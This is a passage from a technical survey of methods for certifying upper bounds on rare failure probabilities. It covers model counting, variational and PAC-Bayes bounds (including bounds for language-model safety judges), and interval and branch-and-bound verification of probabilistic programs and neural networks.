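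Some systems with many connections are also manageable. Suppose engineers have a complete list of the combinations of component failures that cause an accident, and any one of them is enough. The components fail independently, so multiplying their failure probabilities gives the probability of each combination. The sum S of these probabilities is an upper bound on p. Karp and Luby found a way to tighten it by sampling:

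1. Choose a combination from the list, with probability proportional to its own.
2. Make its components fail and draw the states of the others at random.
3. Score 1 if no combination earlier in the list has also occurred, and 0 otherwise.

The average score is exactly p/S, because each accident scores only for the first combination on the list that it contains. With 100 combinations, p/S is at least 0.01, however rare the accident is. If each combination has a probability of one in a billion, S is one in ten million, and 100,000 draws estimate p with a standard error of about 3% of p or less. Multiplying a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the average score by S gives a sound upper bound on p.

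The accident with 40 barriers could also be written as a list of combinations, but the list could have up to 2⁴⁰ entries, about a trillion. A risk can therefore be easier to bound when the accident needs only one thing from a short list to go wrong than when it needs many overlapping things to go wrong together.

### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't determine how slow the best method must be. To get more precise limits, researchers often assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT with n variables requires at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions, so it computes the alarm's probability exactly. If only one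 assignment sets off the alarm, sampling needs about 2ⁿ runs to see it, so for large enough formulas of this type, looking inside the system is far faster than sampling.

"Large enough" means far larger than any real formula. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that its algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in a Computational Complexity blog post, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard technique in practical satisfiability programs.

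Lower limits on running time that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, including one for Bayesian networks. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag showed in 2010 that, if the hypothesis is true, a method that accepts arbitrary networks can be fast only when treewidth is small. Their conclusion now needs a new argument, but it may still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The same post explains that the new algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

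The results of Cooper, Dagum and Luby, and Roth depend on whether P equals NP and on related open questions, not on the exponential time hypothesis.

### Counting with random parity constraints

Satisfiability is hard in the worst case, but programs called SAT solvers solve many large practical formulas. In 1983, Stockmeyer showed that a polynomial number of calls to a perfect solver is enough to approximate the number of solutions to a formula. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* shows that the counting problem remains computationally hard under several other relaxations.

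The method repeatedly cuts the set of solutions roughly in half until it is small enough to list. Each cut uses a random parity constraint. The program selects each variable with probability one half, then flips a coin to decide whether an even or an odd number of the selected variables must be true. Any given solution satisfies this constraint with probability one half, and any two different solutions satisfy it independently of each other. If there are N solutions, m constraints therefore leave N/2ᵐ on average, with a variance no larger than that average.

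ApproxMC, which Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, turns this into a practical tool. It first uses the solver to find solutions to the original formula, up to a threshold. If there are fewer than the threshold, it returns the exact number. Otherwise, it adds random constraints until the number of remaining solutions falls below the threshold, lists them all, and multiplies their number by 2ᵐ, where m is the number of constraints added. It repeats this with new constraints and returns the median result.

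The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate δ. The returned count c then satisfies

P( N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N ) ≥ 1 − δ,

so (1 + ε)c is an upper bound on N with confidence 1 − δ. Dividing it by 2ⁿ gives an upper bound on the alarm's probability.

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Two pigeons must each occupy at least one of five holes and cannot share one. The formula has ten variables, one for each pigeon and hole, and 180 of the 1,024 combinations are solutions. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the threshold is 73 and the tool runs nine rounds. Two parity constraints leave 45 solutions on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. If 46 remain, the round gives 4 × 46 = 184, which is the count the tool returned. The upper bound is 1.8 × 184, or 331 solutions, so the probability is at most 0.32 with 80% confidence,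 compared with a true value of 0.18.

Higher confidence takes fairly little extra computation. Each round misses the tolerance with probability at most 0.36, and the median misses it only if at least five of the nine rounds do, which happens with probability at most about 0.19. About 340 rounds reduce that probability to one in a million. A tighter tolerance requires more computation per round. With ε = 0.1, the threshold rises from 73 to about 1,300 solutions.

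The number of solver calls doesn't increase as the event becomes rarer. If an alarm with 40 coin flips has ten solutions, its probability is about 9 × 10⁻¹², and sampling would need about 330 billion runs without an alarm to certify a bound that low. ApproxMC would list the ten solutions and return the exact answer, provided the solver can prove there are no others. Depending on the formula, that proof may be quick or take impractically long.

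### Weighted sums

In most networks the combinations aren't equally likely. *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees*, a set of slides, expresses the probability that the grass is wet as the total weight of the combinations with wet grass divided by the total weight of all combinations. We can also replace each uneven probability with several fair coin flips. For a pump that fails with probability 0.001, we can use 20 flips and count 1,049 of the 1,048,576 possible results as failures. This rounds the failure probability up slightly, which keeps the bound valid as long as a pump failure can never prevent the accident.

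WISH, which Ermon, Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman published in 2013, handles weights directly. It adds i random parity constraints and asks an optimizer for the largest weight among the combinations that remain. It repeats this several times and takes the median, Mᵢ. Since i constraints leave about one combination in 2ⁱ, Mᵢ is usually close to the weight ranked 2ⁱ-th from the top. WISH does this for every i from 0 to n and estimates the total weight as

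M₀ + Σ 2ⁱ Mᵢ₊₁, summed from i = 0 to i = n − 1.

With the chosen confidence, the estimate is within a factor of 16 of the true total, so multiplying it by 16 gives an upper bound. If the optimizer runs out of time, it may return a weight below the maximum, which can make the estimate too low. Using a proven upper limit on the maximum instead keeps the final bound valid.

### Machine-checked counts

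An upper bound from ApproxMC can also be too low if the solver misses solutions. To address this, Tan and colleagues first proved the tool's (ε, δ) guarantee in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, then modified the tool to produce a certificate for every run, which a verified program checks.

For each round, the certificate contains the number of constraints m, a list of at least 73 solutions that remained with m − 1 constraints, and a list of all the solutions that remained with m. The checker confirms that the listed solutions are genuine and requires a proof that no others remain with m constraints. Without this proof, missed solutions could make the upper bound too low. The checker can ignore the many other solver calls the counter may have made while searching for m. Even if the counter is buggy or designed to mislead, the probability that the checker accepts a count outside the tolerance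 is at most δ. This guarantee requires trustworthy random bits, and it no longer holds if a user reruns the counter until the count is low enough.

Tan and colleagues tested the system on 1,896 problems from areas such as circuit analysis and probabilistic reasoning, allowing each program 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory per problem. The original ApproxMC counted 1,211. The modified version produced certificates for 1,202, and the checker verified 1,018 of those. It ran out of memory on 138 and out of time on the other 46. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting.

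The work also uncovered errors that no developer or user had reported. The solver had a bug in its handling of parity constraints that its usual randomized tests could not have found. ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased, and the published proof omitted the condition that ε be at most 1. Tan and colleagues fixed the software, but their certificates don't yet cover some newer techniques, which raise the number of problems counted from 1,211 to 1,787.

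## Variational bounds

ApproxMC and WISH repeatedly call a solver or optimizer, and a single call can take impractically long. Variational inference avoids these calls by replacing the hard distribution p with a simpler distribution q and adjusting q to be as close to p as possible. It is fast enough for very large models, but the proven bound in its standard output is a lower bound, not the upper bound needed here. The methods that give upper bounds are less common and easier to misuse.

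### The normalizing constant

Suppose three switches tend to match because they share a power supply. A modeler gives each of the eight combinations x a weight w(x), with a factor of 4 for every pair of switches that match. If all three match, the weight is 4³ = 64. Otherwise exactly one pair matches, and the weight is 4. Dividing by the total weight Z turns the weights into probabilities:

p(x) = w(x)/Z, where Z = 2 × 64 + 6 × 4 = 152.

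The probability that all three switches are on is therefore 64/152, or about 0.42. The sum Z is called the normalizing constant. With 300 switches, it has 2³⁰⁰ terms, and computing such sums is #P-hard in general. In a Bayesian calculation, w(x) is the prior probability of x times the probability of the observed data given x, so Z is the overall probability of the data, also called the evidence.

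### The evidence lower bound

Let q be any distribution that is easy to calculate with. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

ln Z = ln Σ q(x) · [w(x)/q(x)] ≥ Σ q(x) ln [w(x)/q(x)].

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It falls short of ln Z by exactly

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)],

the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Raising the ELBO therefore brings q closer to p. *Indirect Variational Inference* (2026) warns that the gap may be substantial when q has to come from a restricted family such as bell curves.

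If q treats the three switches as fair coin flips, the ELBO shows that Z is at least 64. The best q with independent switches raises this bound to 80, still well below 152.

Suppose we weight each combination that causes an accident by its true probability and give every other combination a weight of zero. Z is then the probability of an accident, and we can use the ELBO to calculate a lower bound on it. If q covers only one of several ways an accident can happen, this bound will be below the true probability, and the calculation won't reveal the other ways.

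### An event's probability as a ratio

The ELBO can still be part of an upper bound. Let Z_E be the total weight of the combinations in an event E. Then

p(E) = Z_E / Z,

so an upper bound on Z_E divided by a lower bound on Z is an upper bound on p(E). For the event that all three switches are on, Z_E is exactly 64. With 80 as the lower bound on Z, p(E) is at most 0.80. If q instead links the switches in a chain, the ELBO rises to 146 and the bound improves to 0.44, close to the true 0.42.

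The gap in the ELBO multiplies the ratio by e to the power KL(q‖p). Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, note that this divergence can easily range from 1 to nearly 500. A divergence of 1 gives a factor of 2.7, but a divergence of 21 gives a factor of over a billion, so the bound for a one-in-a-billion event would be vacuous even with an exact numerator.

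Each method must also bound Z in the right direction for its place in the numerator or denominator. Ihler (2012) explains in *Negative Tree Reweighted Belief Propagation* that the mean-field method, in which q's variables are independent, always bounds Z from below, while tree-reweighted belief propagation bounds it from above. Loopy belief propagation is often very accurate, but except in special cases nobody knows whether its answer is too high or too low, so it can't safely be used in either place.

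### Tree-reweighted belief propagation

As with Bayesian networks, sums like Z are easy to compute if the links between variables form a tree. The three switches form a triangle, but removing any one link leaves a chain, which is a tree. There are three such chains, and each link appears in two of them. To compensate for each link's absence from the third chain, we raise the remaining factors in each chain to the power 3/2, which turns 4 into 8.

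Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights under the three chains. For every combination x, the original weight w(x) is the cube root of w₁(x) · w₂(x) · w₃(x). By Hölder's inequality, a sum of such cube roots is at most the cube root of the product of the sums, so

Z ≤ (Z₁ · Z₂ · Z₃)^(1/3).

In each chain, the first switch has two settings, and each of the two links contributes a factor of 8 for a match or 1 for a mismatch. Each chain's total is therefore 2 × 9² = 162. The bound is also 162, which is 6.6% above the true value of 152. Putting 162 in the denominator would give the false bound p(E) ≤ 0.395.

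Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky (2013), in *A new class of upper bounds on the log partition function*, developed this method for arbitrary graphs. A grid of 81 variables has about 8 × 10³³ spanning trees, but they found an equivalent optimization problem whose size depends only on the number of variables and links. For one loop of four variables, their bound was 1.3% above Z with all trees weighted equally and 0.6% above with the best weights. The bounds were also fairly good on grids, but very poor on a graph of nine variables, all linked to each other, where some links favored matches and others mismatches. *Quantifying Variational Approximation for the Log-Partition Function* (2021) notes that the literature had not quantified how tight the bound is for a given model.

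Small errors compound in large models. For 100 separate triangles of switches, the bound would be about 585 times too high.

Stopping the calculation early can also make the bound unsound. The bound is the largest value of a function, so a search that stops before reaching the maximum gives a number below the bound, and possibly below Z. To keep the result sound, the program can turn its last answer into explicit weights for a set of trees, check that these combine to the original weights, and compute each tree's total exactly.

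### The χ upper bound

A second method uses the fact that the average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average:

Z² = (Σ q(x) · [w(x)/q(x)])² ≤ Σ q(x) · [w(x)/q(x)]².

Dieng, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization*, call half the logarithm of the right-hand side the χ upper bound, or CUBO. It exceeds ln Z by ½ ln(1 + χ²(p‖q)), where

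χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(x)²/q(x) − 1

is another measure of how far q is from p. With fair coin flips as q, the CUBO shows that the switches' Z is at most about 258. Together with the ELBO, it places Z between 64 and 258. Including only the weights of combinations in E gives an upper bound on Z_E.

These bounds are sound if we can calculate the sum exactly. For a large model, people usually estimate it by drawing samples from q and taking the logarithm of the average. By Jensen's inequality, this estimate is too low on average, which doesn't harm a lower bound but can push an upper bound below the true value. With one draw from the coin flips, w(x)/q(x) is 32 three-quarters of the time and 512 otherwise, so the "upper bound" on Z is usually 32. More draws soon fix the problem in this small example, but in a large model they can miss a rare combination that accounts for nearly all of Z.

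Dieng and colleagues avoid the bias by estimating the average instead of its logarithm. This helps the program find a good q, but as with importance sampling, an unbiased estimate is not an upper bound. *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (2021) warns that such estimates are usually far off when the ratios are heavy-tailed, with rare but enormous values. A known cap on w(x)/q(x) would allow a sound confidence bound, but the squares would then be unnecessary, because the average of w(x)/q(x) is Z.

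### From a close approximation to an event

Suppose someone has proved that q is close to p and calculates q(E) for a catastrophe E. Pinsker's inequality, which *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives for yes-or-no outcomes, limits the difference:

|p(E) − q(E)| ≤ √(KL(q‖p)/2).

This method guarantees an error of at most one in a million only if the divergence is at most 2 × 10⁻¹². At a divergence of 2, the inequality allows an error of 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

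This is an additive guarantee, so it suits rare events badly. The χ² divergence gives a bound that shrinks with q(E). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

p(E) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)], summed over x in E,
≤ √(Σ q(x) [p(x)/q(x)]²) · √q(E)
= √((1 + χ²(p‖q)) · q(E)).

If χ² is 3 and q(E) is 10⁻¹², p(E) is at most two in a million. The square root makes the bound loose. Even when q is almost identical to p, q(E) must be at most 10⁻¹² to certify that p(E) is at most one in a million.

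Rényi divergences generalize χ² by replacing the square with a power α. *Robust bounds and optimization at the large deviations scale for queueing models* (2020) uses them to bound an event's probability under one model from its probability under another. The exponent on q(E) becomes (α − 1)/α, which is 0.9 for α = 10. As α goes to infinity, the bound becomes q(E) times the largest value of p(x)/q(x). A cap on this ratio also makes importance sampling sound. A larger α requires tighter control of the places where p is much larger than q.

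*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) recommends KL divergence for ordinary probabilities and Rényi divergence for rare events. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence helps only a little. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018), KL(p‖q) gives an informative upper bound only if it is less than −ln q(E), which is 13.8 when q(E) is one in a million. Even a KL(p‖q) of 0.1 would then allow a p(E) of up to 1.2%.

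### Why the usual method drops tails

Suppose a catastrophe has probability 0.001 under p. Let q be the same distribution with the catastrophe removed and everything else scaled up slightly. Then KL(q‖p) is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001. If including the catastrophe would worsen the fit elsewhere by more than 0.001, the best available q leaves it out. A guardrail that used this q to estimate the probability of harm would estimate it as zero.

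This happens because KL(q‖p) weights every error by q, so a region where q is zero adds nothing to the divergence. Giving positive probability to something impossible under p, however, makes the divergence infinite. Dieng and colleagues call the resulting behavior zero-forcing. In contrast, χ²(p‖q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to anything possible under p, so minimizing it tends to make q too wide, which is usually the safer error.

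### Validated error bounds

Huggins and colleagues show that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee accurate averages or variances either. In one of their examples, KL(q‖p) stays below 0.12, but the true variance can exceed the variance of q by any factor.

They therefore combine the two bounds on ln Z. Let D₂ be ln(1 + χ²(p‖q)). Since the CUBO exceeds ln Z by half of D₂ and no ELBO exceeds ln Z,

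D₂ ≤ 2 · (CUBO − ELBO).

They convert this into an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn q into p. That distance bounds the errors in the mean and standard deviation. The theorem requires q to give positive probability to everything possible under p and to have tails light enough for certain averages to be finite. D₂ must also be finite, so they choose a q with heavier tails than a bell curve.

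In practice, Huggins and colleagues estimate the CUBO and ELBO by sampling. They first use a diagnostic to flag importance weights that are too variable to trust, but it can miss a region absent from the samples. They mention that standard inequalities can turn the estimates into high-probability bounds. For the CUBO, this again requires a known limit on the weights.

One test used a standard statistical model of a treatment's effects at eight schools. With a suitable choice of variables, the bound on the error in the mean was 15, while the actual error was 0.14. The overall spread of the distribution was about 10, so the bound was too loose to be useful. With the variables in their original form, the bound was 983.

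A bound on the Wasserstein distance doesn't limit the error in an event's probability, because moving probability a tiny distance can carry it across the threshold for a catastrophe. However, the limits on D₂ can be used in the χ² event bound. The table shows the result for an event with q(E) of one in a million. The regression is a toy problem with two coefficients and 25 data points.

| Approximation | Estimated limit on D₂ | Resulting limit on p(E) |
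|---|---|---|
| Eight schools, original variables | 14 | 1 (vacuous) |
| Eight schools, better variables | 1.6 | 0.0022 |
| Regression, independent coefficients, chosen by ELBO | 8.7 | 0.077 |
| Regression, independent coefficients, chosen by CUBO | 4.9 | 0.012 |
| Regression, correlated coefficients | 0.006 | 0.0010 |

The last approximation is almost exact, yet the limit is 1,000 times q(E). A sharper version of the inequality, p(E) ≤ q(E) + √(χ² · q(E)), lowers the limit to about 0.00008. None of these limits is guaranteed to hold, because the values of D₂ are estimated from samples.

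*How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (2022) gives computable bounds for a different approximation, a bell curve centered on the peak of p. The bounds cover total variation distance, the largest difference between p(E) and q(E) over all events E. They therefore apply to catastrophes, but again only with an additive error.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") put an upper limit on how often a trained model will make mistakes on new examples. They let an analyst use the same data for training and certification. Before seeing the data, she chooses a distribution P over possible models, called the prior. After training, she chooses another distribution Q, called the posterior, which may put all its probability on one model. The bound holds even if P is a bad guess and Q doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

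Let R̂ be the average error rate of models drawn from Q on n independent examples, and let R be their average error rate on new examples from the same distribution. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* gives a version due to Seeger and Maurer. With confidence 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

kl(R̂‖R) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n,

where kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). If the models make no errors on the data, the left-hand side is −ln(1 − R), so

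R ≤ 1 − exp(−[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n).

This sets a floor on the bound. Even if Q equals P, so that training has changed nothing, certifying an error rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 11.8 million examples without an error. If KL(Q‖P) is 100, it takes 113 million. The Clopper–Pearson bound requires 3.0 million error-free examples from a separate test set.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) states an older version, in which R is at most R̂ plus the square root of half the right-hand side above. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) points out that when there are no errors, this version shrinks only as 1/√n, while Seeger's shrinks as 1/n. With Q equal to P, the older version would need about 9.3 trillion examples to give a bound of one in a million.

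### PAC-Bayes bounds for language models

A language model has billions of parameters, so KL(Q‖P) can easily exceed the number of examples. Researchers reduce this divergence by compressing what the model learns and choosing a prior that favors short descriptions. A change to the model that takes b bits to write down then adds only about 0.69b to the divergence.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply this to models that label chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. They start from an existing judge and train a small set of adjustments on labeled examples. With the standard adjustment method, LoRA, describing the adjustments takes 0.8 million to 28 million bits on their largest dataset, and every bound is vacuous. Their own variant can describe the adjustments to an eight-billion-parameter model in about 80 bits.

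On 300,567 examples, their best bound on a judge's error rate was 16.9% at 95% confidence, only slightly above the measured test error of 16.2%. That is still a high error rate for a judge. Judges trained with standard LoRA had test errors of 14.0% to 14.6%, so the compression that makes a bound possible also somewhat reduces accuracy. On a dataset of only 792 examples, the best bounds for the five judges ranged from 36.0% to 39.5%.

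Even a perfect judge wouldn't lower the bound to catastrophic-risk levels. With an 80-bit description and no errors on all 300,567 examples, the formula would still give a bound of about one in 4,100. A separate test set of the same size, also with no errors, would give about one in 100,000. Both figures bound the rate of wrong labels, not the probability that a chatbot causes harm.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtain lower bounds on the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model that they trained by rewarding correct answers. These are equivalent to upper bounds on its error rate. The bounds cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million training tasks per subject, and were within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy. To save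 computing time, they measured accuracy on only 4,096 of the training tasks. Allowing for this sampling adds 2.2 percentage points to the bound on the error rate, so the bound could not have been below 2.2% even for a model with perfect scores.

Researchers have also obtained bounds for much larger models, but on the average quality of next-token predictions. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treat each token as a data point and reach non-vacuous bounds for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses a similar bound to explain why larger models' predictions carry over better to new text. A model that predicts text well on average can still write something catastrophic once in a million answers.

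Most of these methods certify a compressed model. Bazinet and colleagues certify the original model by comparing it with a simpler substitute. If the substitute's error rate is at most a, and the two models disagree on at most a fraction b of inputs, then the original's error rate is at most a + b. They estimate b from unlabeled examples, which are easy to collect. They tested the method on models up to GPT-2. Because b is estimated from samples, the 3/n rule still limits how low the bound on b can go.

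When labeled data are plentiful, a separate test set usually gives a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) found that the sharpest test-set bounds gave better guarantees than the PAC-Bayes bounds studied, even in small synthetic problems. Lamb and colleagues got tighter bounds from PAC-Bayes when they held out very little data for testing, but test-set bounds became tighter once they held out about 10% of the two smallest datasets, or 1% of a dataset of 29,000 examples.

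PAC-Bayes bounds also require that the prior not depend on the examples used for certification. If the original judge had been trained on those examples, the bound would be invalid. Lamb and colleagues assume that the chatbot, its settings and the distribution of prompts stay the same after certification. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail when the tasks change, unless labeled examples of the new tasks are available.

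## Interval bounds for probabilistic programs and neural networks

A bound from test data, including a PAC-Bayes bound, always has some chance of being wrong, because the data may be unrepresentative. Interval methods run a program on whole ranges of inputs at once instead of on samples. If the program and the distribution of its inputs are described correctly, the bound holds with certainty. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of inputs and the shape of the failure region, and much less on how rare failures are.

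### Cells that may fail and cells that must fail

Suppose a device carries two loads, X and Y, and fails if their sum exceeds 1.9. The loads are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The failures fill a right triangle with legs of length 0.1 in one corner of the unit square, so the true failure probability p is 0.005.

To bound p without knowing the triangle's area, we can divide the square into a 10 by 10 grid of cells, each with probability 0.01. If X lies between a and b, and Y lies between c and d, then X + Y lies between a + c and b + d. Computer scientists call this replacement of numbers by ranges interval abstraction. In the corner cell, where both loads are between 0.9 and 1, the sum is between 1.8 and 2, so the device may fail. In every other cell the sum is at most 1.9, so it can't. Then

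Σ P(cell), over cells that must fail ≤ p ≤ Σ P(cell), over cells that may fail.

Only one cell can fail, and it isn't certain to, so p is between 0 and 0.01. On a 20 by 20 grid, each cell has probability 0.0025. Three cells can fail, and one of them is certain to, except at a single corner point that has probability zero, so p is between 0.0025 and 0.0075.

A program can save work by splitting only the undecided cells, which may or may not fail. Starting from the 10 by 10 grid and splitting the undecided cells into quarters five times takes 224 cells in all and gives an upper bound of 0.00516. A uniform grid with the same precision has 102,400 cells.

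Rare failures can be just as easy to bound. If the device fails only when the sum exceeds about 1.999955, p is one in a billion. Starting from the whole square and splitting the undecided corner 14 times requires computing 56 ranges and gives an upper bound on p of 3.7 in a billion. To certify that bound by sampling at 95% confidence, a tester would need about 800 million runs without a failure.

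### More inputs and wider ranges

With ten intervals per input, a system with five inputs has 100,000 cells and one with nine inputs has a billion. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 inputs and would need 10³⁰⁷² cells. Splitting only the undecided cells helps, but these cells lie along the whole boundary between failure and success. If the boundary is smooth and there are d inputs, halving the gap between the bounds takes roughly 2^(d−1) times as many cells, which is a factor of 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 256 for nine.

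When there are too many cells to keep splitting, a tester can again combine proof with sampling by drawing inputs only from the undecided cells. On the 10 by 10 grid, the only undecided cell has probability 0.01, and half of the inputs in it cause a failure. With 10,000 samples from that cell, a typical upper bound on p at 95% confidence is 0.0051, compared with 0.0063 for the same number of samples from the whole square. Unlike the bound from the grid alone, the combined bound is not certain.

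Ranges can also be wider than necessary. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1. An overly wide range can only turn a decided cell into an undecided one, so the bounds remain valid but become looser.

### Bounds for probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program draws random numbers and can take observed data into account. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) applies interval abstraction to such programs with a tool called GuBPI. In one example, a lost pedestrian starts at a random distance of up to 3 km from home on a long road and repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until reaching home. A step counter, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1 km, then shows a total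 of 1.1 km. The task is to infer where the pedestrian started.

GuBPI replaces each random draw with an interval. A sequence of intervals, one per draw, serves as a cell. If the first draw is between 0.2 and 0.3 and the second is between 0 and 0.5, the cell's probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The tool runs the program on these intervals to get a range for the result.

To take the data into account, the program gives each run a weight that measures how well the run predicts the observation. A walk of 1.1 km gets a high weight and a walk of 2 km gets almost none. On a cell, the weight is also a range. For an event E, GuBPI computes

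upper(E) = Σ P(cell) · (largest weight in the cell), over cells whose result may lie in E,
lower(E) = Σ P(cell) · (smallest weight in the cell), over cells whose result must lie in E.

The cells in the upper sum have to cover all possible draws, because a missing cell could contain part of E. The cells in the lower sum must not overlap, or the sum would count some draws twice. As with the variational bounds on a ratio, upper(E) divided by lower(all outcomes) is an upper bound on the probability of E given the data.

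The device with two loads shows how this division loosens the bound. Suppose an alarm sounds when the sum of the loads exceeds 1.5, which has probability 0.125. The probability of failure given the alarm is 0.005/0.125 = 0.04. On the 10 by 10 grid, the cells where the alarm must sound have a total probability of 0.10, so the upper bound is 0.01/0.10 = 0.10. On the 20 by 20 grid, the bound falls to 0.067. If the data are so unusual that no cell on the grid is certain to match them, the denominator is zero and the bound is vacuous.

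The pedestrian may take any number of steps, so GuBPI can't follow every walk to its end with a finite list of cells. For the remaining walks, it derives a rougher range for the result and the weight from the program's text. Beutner and colleagues prove that the bounds are always valid. They also prove that the bounds come arbitrarily close to the truth with enough cells, possibly infinitely many, if the program ends with probability 1 and meets some technical conditions. One condition restricts repeated use of the same random draw, because of the problem with x − x.

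Two standard samplers gave clearly different results on the pedestrian problem. The importance sampler's output was within GuBPI's bounds. The other sampler was a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in the widely used system Pyro, and its output violated the bounds, so it had to be wrong. Pyro's code apparently relies on every run making the same number of random draws, which is not true of the pedestrian problem.

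GuBPI generally performs poorly on programs that make many random draws, because the number of paths through the program grows exponentially. Beutner and colleagues recommend it mainly for testing samplers on small examples. A sampler that passes such a test could still be wrong on a larger program.

### Programs with loops

In *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) consider programs whose variables are whole numbers. They illustrate the problem with a puzzle: if someone throws a fair die until it shows a 6, and every throw turns out to be even, how many throws were there on average? The answer is 1.5, because a long series of throws would probably have included an odd number. Many people answer three, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6.

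Their simpler method follows the loop for a fixed number of rounds and assumes that an unfinished run could end with any result. After ten throws, the probability that the game is still going with no odd number is (1/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The games that have ended by then with no odd number have total probability almost exactly 0.25. Given that all throws were even, the probability of needing more than ten is at most about 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, compared with a true value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The method works for any program in their language, but it can't bound the average number of throws because it doesn't limit how long the unfinished games could last.

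Their more advanced method searches for a bound on the whole distribution that shrinks by a fixed factor each time the loop repeats. If a solver finds one, the probability of a result of n falls at least exponentially as n grows. The bound also gives upper limits on the average result and on the probability of exceeding any given size. This is useful for harms with no maximum size, because sampling alone can't bound their average.

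Such a bound doesn't always exist. For example, no exponential bound can hold if the probability of very large outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Zaiser and colleagues found exponential bounds for most of the programs with loops that they collected from the literature. Their language excludes continuous distributions, and their search for bounds doesn't scale to very large programs.

### Branch and bound for neural networks

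A neural network is also a program, and its inputs may be random. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a simple function to it, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU neuron's inputs x and y are both between 0 and 1 and its weighted sum is 2x − y, the sum is between −1 and 2, so the output is between 0 and 2. Repeating this calculation through all the layers gives a range for the network's output. The CROWN method gives tighter ranges by bounding the output between two linear functions of the network's inputs, in which contributions from the same input can partly cancel.

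Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use CROWN to bound the probability that a network breaks a rule:

1. Start with one cell that contains every possible input.
2. Choose the undecided cells with the highest probability and compute the network's output range on each.
3. If no output in a cell breaks the rule, subtract the cell's probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1.
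4. If every output in the cell breaks the rule, add the cell's probability to the lower bound, which starts at 0.
5. Split the remaining cells in two and go back to step 2.

The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the program, and under mild conditions they converge to the true probability.

Boetius and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that help crewless aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For three of the networks, the table shows bounds on the share of inputs that produce an output violating a safety rule, when all inputs in the permitted range are equally likely.

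| Network | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

The exact values come from an older program that took 4.6 to 12.4 hours per network on different hardware. The new method ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

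Sampling would give a tighter upper bound much sooner. For network 4,9, a typical set of 10,000 random inputs contains 15 violations, which gives a bound of 0.23% at 95% confidence, and a computer can run a network of this size on all of them in under a second. An hour of branch and bound gives a bound of 0.29%, which holds with certainty.

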